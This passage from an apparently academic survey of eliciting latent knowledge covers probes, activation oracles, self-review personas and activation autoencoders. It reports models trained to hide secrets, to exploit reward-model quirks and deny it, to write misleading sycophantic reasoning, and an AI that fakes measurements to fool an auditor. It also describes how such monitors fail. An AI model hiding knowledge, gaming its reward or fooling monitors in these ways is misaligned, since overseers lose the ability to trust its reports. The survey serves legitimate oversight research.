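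A translator for the vault could make the same error by joining a direction that distinguishes the training scenes to an unrelated direction that changes the forecast. The deletion test suggests how to detect this error, because it checks Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, which the carry variable seems to fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also requires that a representation be used, and that it be capable of being wrong. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not unique either.

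Restricting the map also has a drawback, because the right map may not be simple. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so a linear map can't separate them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported that no case was known in which a variable in a large pretrained language model needed a nonlinear map, but Sutter and colleagues cite work in which such models represent numbers on a helix. The honest translation may be far more complex in ARC's worst case, where it may be longer than a model of a person. A limit strict enough to exclude every scrambled dictionary might then also exclude the correct one.

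### Where a concept stops

Even when a map works on familiar cases, it may be unclear how far a human concept extends. Another Alignment Forum essay tries to use this to argue against *automated ontology identification*, which is any automatic method for finding our concepts inside a predictor from a limited set of answers. The essay supposes that such a method guarantees that the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, and that it correctly answers yes in at least one case that people could not label.

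Developers could then add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor and repeat. If there are 1,000 cases and people can label 600, the process ends after at most 400 rounds, with a collection of reporters that answers every case correctly. The essay questions this result because people decide how to extend a concept to something unfamiliar partly by what they want the concept for. If the training answers contained only plain facts, it is unclear how the method could have learned what people want.

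One of the writers gave the example of a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. All the organs look healthy, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. We would not want the reporter to call this dog healthy. But a mirror-image diamond is still a diamond for every purpose its owner has. Geometry alone doesn't explain why mirroring matters for the dog and not for the diamond.

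The writers admit that they have no formal impossibility result. Their argument also needs a suitable predictor in every round, and they don't show that one can always be found. Commenters raised other objections:

- A concept need not have a boundary that covers every case. The reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the search could choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe.
- The essay begins with questions that have objective answers but ends with cases where the question itself becomes unclear. Assuming that the method works on these as well is a much stronger assumption, so it is less surprising that strange things follow.
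- The process might stop early, for example once it has reached everything that follows logically from the training answers.

These replies seem good enough for *narrow elicitation*, getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous right answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted only this. The dog example is still a problem for these replies, because the owner who asks whether the dog is healthy doesn't know that the question has become ambiguous. A reporter would have to detect the ambiguity, and the replies don't explain how it would.

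### Natural latents

The arguments so far for one correct translation rely on restricting the map between the world-model and human language. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which concepts are certain to have a translation, whatever the other side's world-model looks like. They point out that translation works in practice, since babies learn new words from a handful of examples.

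In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or *latent*, written Λ. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

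If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Anyone who knew the state of Bob's latent could therefore in principle work out the state of Alice's.

For example, suppose the lamp in the vault is either red or white, and two cameras photograph different walls. Each picture shows the colour of the light and its own random speckle. The colour is natural because it explains everything the pictures have in common and can be worked out from either one. Bob may think in terms of wavelengths and the age of the bulb, or he may just store the whole first picture. Either way, the colour can be computed from what he has. If Alice cared about the speckle in the first picture, she would have no such guarantee, because Bob might not record it.

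The converse of the theorem also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob could choose, her latent must therefore be readable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results tolerate small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that the coin's exact bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Someone who thinks only about whether the coin favours heads or tails can therefore translate from someone who thinks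 in exact biases.

This is the best answer so far to the claim that nothing constrains a translation, but its conditions fit the vault badly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras. If a thief fakes both, neither image determines whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails. The diamond's presence may well be close to natural over other parts of the world, such as what a scale under the pedestal would read and what a hand on the pedestal would feel. But the theorem also requires the person and the AI to make the same predictions about those parts, and ELK matters most where the AI predicts better than the person. The theorem also shows that a function exists without showing how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

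### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

The lack of a guarantee matters less if different networks tend to learn the same concepts anyway. Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that all sufficiently large vision models converge on the same representation, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version on *text embeddings*, the vectors that search engines and similar programs use to represent what a text is about.

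Two embedding models normally give completely different vectors for the same text. With a list of matching pairs, learning to convert one kind into the other would be routine. Jha and colleagues did it without any pairs, using a million text passages for one model and a different million for the other. Their method, vec2vec, sends both kinds of vector through a shared space and trains the translation to meet three main requirements:

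1. Translating a vector and then translating it back should return the original.
2. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
3. Two texts that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

To test it, they translated the vector of a text and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text. They tried 20 combinations of source and target model. In 14 of them, using the source vector without translating it was hopeless, with a success rate of about 0%, and vec2vec was right between 82% and 100% of the time. (In the other six, the untranslated vectors already worked almost perfectly. All six involve models built on the same underlying network design, so they are weak evidence of convergence.)

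This is relevant to the four-state predictor. None of the three requirements depends on what any text means, so a scrambled translation could also satisfy them if reshuffling the vectors left their geometry unchanged. The high scores imply that, at least for these models, the geometry is irregular enough to leave essentially one good match.

The result was weaker on unusual material. For one pair of models, the success rate was 84% on text like that used in training, 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records, although some other pairs still reached 100% on the records. The embedding models also have a lot in common, since they all learned from human writing to put similar texts close together. A predictor that learned from cameras and found better concepts than ours could differ from us far more. Networks could even converge on concepts that people don't share.

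### Matching beliefs instead of words

Another way to get a single correct translation is to change what counts as correct. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein wanted to interpret the messages that cooperating AI agents send each other, which are lists of numbers. They had no examples of correct translations. They counted a message and an English sentence as having the same meaning if both produced the same belief about the world in a listener.

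Suppose an agent's message raises a listener's probability of theft from 5% to 90%. "The diamond is gone" raises it to 95%, and "the light is off" leaves it at 5%, so the first is the better translation. "Rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" produce the same expectations about what is running past, so this standard would treat them as the same message. Quine's puzzle remains, but it no longer affects the translation. The standard is also stricter than testing whether another network can rebuild a message from its translation, because a private code would pass that test.

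Andreas and colleagues could compare two listeners' beliefs because both were about the same set of situations. The vault's owner has no shared set to use, because comparing the AI's belief about the diamond with a person's already requires c. Comparing only beliefs about future observations partly solves this, much as de Blanc compared two ontologies by their predictions. In the four-state predictor, state 3 leads to an empty pedestal once a guard repairs the camera, and so does "the diamond is gone, and somebody has faked the camera". This match rules out the second dictionary. Comparing predictions doesn't help with differences that never show up in any observation both sides can describe.

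### What each side has to give up

To show that the vault's owner has a problem, a sceptic needs rival translations that disagree about the diamond. The examples of such rivals depend on assuming either that only the teacher's answers count as evidence or that any invertible map is allowed. Anyone who accepts the network's own operations as evidence, and prefers simple maps to contrived ones, has to reject both assumptions. Rivals such as Quine's rabbit parts would survive, but they give the owner the same answer. A sceptic who relies on them can still argue that translation is indeterminate, but not that this makes honest answers impossible.

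Those who believe there is one correct translation have to accept that success on a test doesn't identify it. True answers are not enough, and neither are successful swaps, even with linear maps. They also need an assumption about how networks encode knowledge, most naturally that the right map is fairly simple. In ARC's worst case, that assumption is false. It is therefore hard to see how a researcher could both rely on simplicity to exclude the scrambled dictionaries and demand a method that works for every possible predictor.

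They may also have to stop insisting on a single translation. *Constituting What Counts* argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of the world, and that trust depends more on common ground between them than on the AI learning the right ontology. It proposes that people should decide which objects there are and that the AI should infer what happens to them. In the vault example, the owner would supply "diamond" and "pedestal", and the AI would report the theft. Several translations could work equally well, as long as they agree on whether the diamond is gone.

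## Reading knowledge from activations with trained readers

To test whether a reader of activations is honest, an experimenter has to know what information the model has. Researchers either ask questions whose answers they can check, or train a fact, a secret or an aim into a model and test whether a tool can recover it. A high score isn't enough to show honesty, because a human simulator, which predicts what the evaluator would say, also scores well whenever people know the answer. The experiment has to include cases where the simulator's answer would differ from an honest translation.

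### Probes that look for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without giving them any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A language model reads both texts, and the method records an activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" ones, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then searches for the probe p that minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

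[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" text and the "No" text being true. The first term is zero when they add to 1. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have a perfect score. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

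Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. Another test by Burns and colleagues matters more for ELK. They began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most models resisted this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the activations still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving.

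However, nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve as low a loss as one tracking truth. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question contains the letter k, and the reverse when it doesn't. What CCS finds in practice therefore depends on which property stands out most in the activations.

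To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Even when the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on the specific topic.

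The probes that tracked Alice's opinions made the human simulator's mistake on a small scale. The result also confirms that coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief, is not enough on its own, since Alice's opinions can be as coherent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to have the same problem, because a language model represents what the people in a text believe as well as anything the model itself has inferred.

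### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that have the knowledge to answer correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a particular systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contains Bob, a model accepts the answer to an addition problem if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, or accepts a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. They trained a quirky model for each combination of 8 language models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

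The main experiment simulates the position of someone who can check only easy cases. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. In training, the right answer always matched the model's output, so a probe could have learned to predict either. The test distinguishes the two because the model gives Bob's answers when Bob is in the prompt.

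They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement each probe achieved:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on right answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap, or 89% when the test questions weren't also harder than the training questions. The probes worked best on the middle layers. On later layers, their outputs sometimes matched what the model was about to write.

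CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained as its inventors intended, on all the questions without labels. However, CCS probes rarely switched to following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that also rarely switches but learns from labels.

These results are encouraging, because the probes kept giving right answers where the model's output was wrong and the questions were harder than any in training. But they show that probes can separate truth from the model's output, which isn't quite what ELK needs. Training taught each model what Alice would say, and Alice was always right, so a probe that reads "Alice's answer" from the activations would score exactly the same as one that reads "the true answer". The reverse experiment gives some evidence for this worry, because probes trained on Bob's answers also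 failed to follow the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. The network may always represent both characters' answers, with nothing to mark either one as what it believes.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector using only the probes' readings on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston and colleagues later tested detectors on quirky models and found none that worked across all models and tasks, which makes the earlier result look less dependable.

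### Tampering with the measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues' *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns ARC's vault into computer code. Each example is a short program that creates a vault with a diamond in it, which a protector and a robber then act on. Three measurements record how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, fixes the shine reading at the diamond's value and makes the description always mention a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still look normal.

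The researchers start with a model that predicts the measurements accurately, including the faked ones, and try to turn it into a detector of the diamond. They give it 5,000 simple programs whose measurements are labeled as right, and another 20,000 programs whose measurements come without that label. In 10% of the unlabeled programs, the measurements are all good but the diamond is gone. The score is the probability that the detector rates a program with a real diamond above one with faked measurements. A model that has only learned to predict good measurements can't distinguish these programs, so the test separates something very like the two reporters.

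Another of the four datasets consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor checks whether it did by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories the AI builds a fake website instead of earning the money. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none scored as high as a model trained on the true labels.

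Nobody had taught these models whether the diamond was there. Mallen and colleagues consider this a drawback because it makes the setting less like supervising a capable model that knows the answer. For ELK it seems more like an advantage, because the vault's owner can't train the predictor on the diamond's true location in the difficult cases either. A truth that researchers trained into a model may also be easier to find than one the model inferred.

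### What has changed since 2023

Many of the target models that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 hide a word, an instruction or an aim and refuse to reveal it when asked, whereas earlier ones gave systematically wrong answers. Probes still work well on some of the newer models. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide one of five words, and linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations. But the probes may have succeeded partly by recognising some other trace of training in each trained copy of the model. Detectors that read activations did less well on Cooney's models with hidden beliefs.

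The larger change is that newer readers answer any question asked in English. A probe reads only one property, and somebody has to think of that property and collect examples of it. With a probe, the owner of the vault would have to know in advance to look for a corrupted camera memory.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. They built on LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024 for narrower tasks. The oracle begins as a copy of the model that it will examine, the target. To use it, a researcher proceeds as follows:

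1. Run the target on some text and record its activations, usually from a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer's number, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then the question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. At an early layer, add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the corresponding placeholder.
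4. Let the oracle finish running and write its answer.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. If h has length 5 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 5 before adding it, so that activations from different layers arrive at the same scale. When the researchers replaced h with v instead of adding it, the activations grew enormously during training.

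The oracle learns from about a million examples.

| Type of example | Number | Typical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which words came just before or after this? |
| Classifying a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Describing a chatbot's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

The examples in the first row take almost no effort to produce, because any text supplies both the question and the answer. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three types.

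This is very close to the training setup that ARC worried about. A person reading the text could supply the answers in all three rows, so the training rewards an oracle equally for translating the target's state and for working out what that person would say. The evidence in the oracle's favor is its performance on information that the text doesn't contain.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models that keep secrets. Twenty of them play Taboo, each giving hints about a word such as "moon" without using it. The oracle has to name the word from activations on a prompt asking for it and the model's harmless reply. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. Other models follow an extra instruction given in code, which the oracle reported correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The oracle also did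 better than all the earlier internal tools on a third type of secret, the gender that the model assumes its user has. Ordinary prompting did better than the oracle on one of the three types.

To test whether the oracle could help uncover hidden aims, the researchers trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each trained model and the original model a request for a joke, subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's, and gave the oracle the difference. Another AI then used the oracle's descriptions to say what the training had changed. Its answers averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with the best earlier tool. A score of 2 means the answer identified the rough subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. Most of the models behaved well on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

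The Taboo result is good evidence against mere imitation. The word was not in the text, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret. Even an oracle that perfectly reconstructed the prompt, or predicted what a person would conclude from it, would have had to guess. But 21% is far below what an owner would want before approving a plan. The oracle also gives its wrong answers in the same tone as its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answer is a plain sentence with no sign of how certain it is.

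### Whose knowledge is it?

An oracle could answer correctly without translating anything about the target. It could reconstruct the input text from the activations, which contain a lot of information about it, and answer from that text. It could also answer from its own knowledge, since it is a language model too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They used Patchscopes, a method that puts activations into a model without training it to read them, and an older reader trained on LatentQA's data. They call information *privileged* if one can get it only by looking inside the target.

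They began with a common benchmark of questions about things like a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader averaged 64%. An ordinary copy of the same model, given the question and the text but no activations, also averaged 64%. On a second model, the copy averaged 68% and the reader 61%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. With activations for the whole text, this worked about as well as the reader on most of the questions. High scores on this benchmark are therefore no evidence of what the target knows beyond its input.

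To build a test that does require privileged information, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. The reader received activations from a text that did not give the attributes. In the version where all the names and attributes were fantasy, both the trained reader and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When the researchers also trained the reader on these biographies, it began to answer.

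They also reversed the roles and gave the reader facts that the target had never learned. The trained reader still gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these will have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful reader would have found nothing to report and would not have answered. This is a serious failure for an owner, because a reader trained on facts about diamonds and thieves could describe the vault convincingly from its own knowledge rather than the predictor's.

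Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training data and got a better result. They used invented people whose attributes they had shuffled, so that a person's name gave no clue to their country or food. For their open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so it must have got at least some of this information from the activations. The low scores may also be partly due to the trained target models. These gave the right attribute over 80% of the time on open questions but were barely better than guessing on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have contained the facts in a robust form.

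A reader that answers from its own knowledge has the same flaw as a *human simulator*, because its answer would stay the same if the target believed something else. The name doesn't quite fit, though, since the reader simulates neither the evaluator nor the target. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes the reader's reliance on its own knowledge to the question-and-answer format, which mixes extracting information from the activation with composing an answer.

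### Oracles on safety tasks

In 2026, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* described what happened when researchers tried Karvonen's published oracles on problems that auditors might have. They designed three of the tasks so that reconstructing the text would not help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all three:

- The target got an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to give the answer before the target wrote any of it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
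- The target changed its answer to please the user, then wrote reasoning that defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.
- The target got a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle could not say what was confusing it.

The arithmetic result is less clear than it looks, because nobody showed that the target had computed the answer by then. The flattering answer is closer to ELK, since the written reasoning would mislead a person and the true reason is inside the model.

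In another task, the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and the oracle had to explain why. The oracle did better on this task. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would turn back for a different reason. However, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the point where the researchers had taken the activations. The researchers also asked oracles about subjects that Chinese models censor, such as Tiananmen Square. The oracle was a copy of such a model and had learned the same facts, and its answers came mostly from its own knowledge.

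The oracles did show some ability on tasks closer to their training. They could pick the most likely of several reasons for turning back, and they detected when researchers had slightly altered the target's activations before the change showed in its writing. The study recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without any activations. This check is easy to do, and a reader that does equally well without activations is not translating them.

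### Repairs

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix these problems and found that one of them was partly a measurement error. Oracles built on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattering answers, the original oracle was right 50% of the time. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the oracle's answers did not show. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It compares the scores of the two words and asks the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes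 last.

The repairs themselves raised the oracle's average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing:

- **Better questions.** Another AI splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but possible to answer from its activations. This change alone raised the score to 0.310.
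- **The target's own writing.** Predicting nearby words in text that the target wrote, instead of text from the web, raised the score to 0.274 when it was the only change.
- **More layers.** A layer 62% of the way through the network worked better than one in the middle, and five neighbouring layers together worked better still.
- **A stronger signal.** Doubling the size of the added activation helped only slightly overall, but it reduced invented details noticeably.

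The third item is uncertain, because the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* says that using several layers brought no substantial improvement. The repaired oracle was also much less vague, though its score was still far from perfect. In separate experiments, oracles trained on particular tasks never did better than simple linear probes.

They recommend two further measures that need no new training. The first is to give the oracle more activations. When it had to explain why a model was about to change course, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty, which was better than asking the target model the same question with the full text. The second is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight agree. On Taboo, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, up from 46.6% without this filter, but only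 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer.

Agreement removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't remove a human simulator's mistakes, which are consistent. The new training questions have a similar limit. The AI that writes them takes the answers from the target's later text, so the oracle learns to predict what the target will write. If the target knew about a theft but went on to write that the diamond was safe, the oracle would be rewarded for answering "safe".

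### When training teaches an oracle not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle did worse when trained on the suspect model itself than when trained on the original model, which hides nothing. They made 20 models that each hide a word, trained an oracle on activations from each, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original model. On the models that gave hints freely and had been trained only on the word-hiding game, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with a different word named it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model with the same word only 35%.

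Probes could still find the word inside the oracle when the oracle did not say it, so the failure was in reporting the word. The word was suppressed in the middle to late layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because nearly every training activation contained it, whatever the right answer was. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse outright, which were harder for every oracle.

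For the vault, this suggests that a reporter could fail even without imitating people. If the predictor's activations constantly contained some idea that no training question ever required in its answer, the reporter might learn to leave that idea out. An oracle trained on a different, cleaner model seems safer, provided the two models are similar enough for it to read both.

### Asking the model to report on itself

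In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train the model to review its own behaviour, rather than training a separate reader. They add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model answers the user, so training it can't change the answer. Afterwards they switch the adapter on and insert a sentence such as "I should honestly review if I did anything wrong". The model then takes on what they call an honest persona and writes a review that ends with a pass or a fail.

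The researchers tried to avoid training a human simulator. If a reviewer who sees only the response could write the training reviews, the model could learn to imitate that reviewer. So the researchers had the target answer each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Another AI, which saw both answers and knew which instructions had led to each, wrote the reviews.

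They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B inspired by Anthropic's auditing research. This model had learned to exploit a list of invented preferences in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for giving countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. None of the training reviews mentioned these preferences.

| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed |
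| --- | --- | --- |
| The biased model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the response | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with the adapter off until the response ends | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The third row is hard to explain as imitation of an outside reviewer, because an outsider couldn't have known the invented preferences. Some of the reviews name the preference that the model had exploited. When asked to describe itself in an empty conversation, the model often listed several of these preferences, such as asking for tips when it answers in German. In the comparison with the second row, some of the difference between 46.1% and 96.6% may come from practice rather than inside knowledge, because the ordinary Llama had no training in reviewing.

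In the fourth row, the adapter stays off until the response ends, so the persona works from the same internal states that produced the response. In the third row, the adapter is already on while the model rereads the text, which makes those states slightly different. The third row's better result therefore shows that the model has information about its preferences and can detect them in a text. It is weaker evidence that the persona reports what was going on when the model wrote that text, which is what a vault owner would care about.

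To estimate how much the method relies on surface cues, Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions in the test examples, pairing those that encouraged a fault with the neutral responses and vice versa. The accuracy of a model that had trained on its own responses fell by 9.2 percentage points. When the same model had trained on another model's responses, whose intentions it could not have known, its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge. The estimate is rough because it assumes that surface cues matter equally in both cases, but it suggests that the persona uses both surface cues and self-knowledge. Few other studies have tried to measure how much each contributes to a method's accuracy.

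The persona also did better than linear probes. On Qwen3 14B, it was right 93.9% of the time on subjects it had trained on and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for the probes. It did badly at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on that subject. The researchers suggest that a model may not represent an invented number as false when writing it, in which case it would have no latent knowledge to report. When an automated attacker targeted the review directly, the persona passed harmful content after about four attempts on average, although one added sentence made a Qwen model resist for fifty attempts.

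Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training, which tells a model during training how good each answer's judge is, uses no activations. Besides the experiment on sums, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each response with its position. They then asked for a response labelled unbiased, a label the model had never seen in training. Judged on pairs of requests from opposite sides, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with randomly assigned labels. The improvement therefore came from what the labels meant.

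This method trains the model to simulate evaluators and relies on the model's idea of a perfect evaluator to produce the truth. It does not try to separate translation from simulating the evaluator. In the vault, nothing in the training would distinguish a judge who knows everything the predictor knows from a very careful person watching the video. The labels also recovered only a little under half of the even-handedness lost to biased training. Before that training, the same Llama model was even-handed 82.0% of the time.

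## Translating activations into English and back

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, and Dietz's honest persona learned from reviews by an AI that knew which fault to look for. For most of what happens inside a network, nobody has the answers. One way to check a translation without a reference copy is to have a second translator turn it back into the original language and see how much has changed. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does this with activations. It consists of two language models, a *verbalizer* that describes an activation in English and a *reconstructor* that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

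Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it on three of Anthropic's Claude models. At about the same time, Chalnev independently built a very similar pair for a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

ARC objected to prize entries with a similar design because the reporter could pass the information in a code. A good reconstruction therefore helps the vault's owner only if the English means the same thing to the reconstructor as to the owner.

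### Training without an answer key

Both models start as copies of the target, the model whose activations they will translate. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. A round trip has four steps:

1. The target reads some text. The researchers record its activation h at one position, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network, and scale it to length 1.
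2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer does not see the text.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
4. The reconstructor reads z and outputs AR(z), its guess at h.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here E stands for the average over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

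FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the target produces just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, or 0.2 on average. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A reconstructor that ignored the explanations and always guessed (0.5, 0.5) would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

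An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

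In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the verbalizer has no text to copy. It writes several explanations for each activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. If four explanations gave squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the first would become more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to estimate activations more accurately from the verbalizer's explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it was at the end of the warm start. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this is meant to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person cannot understand.

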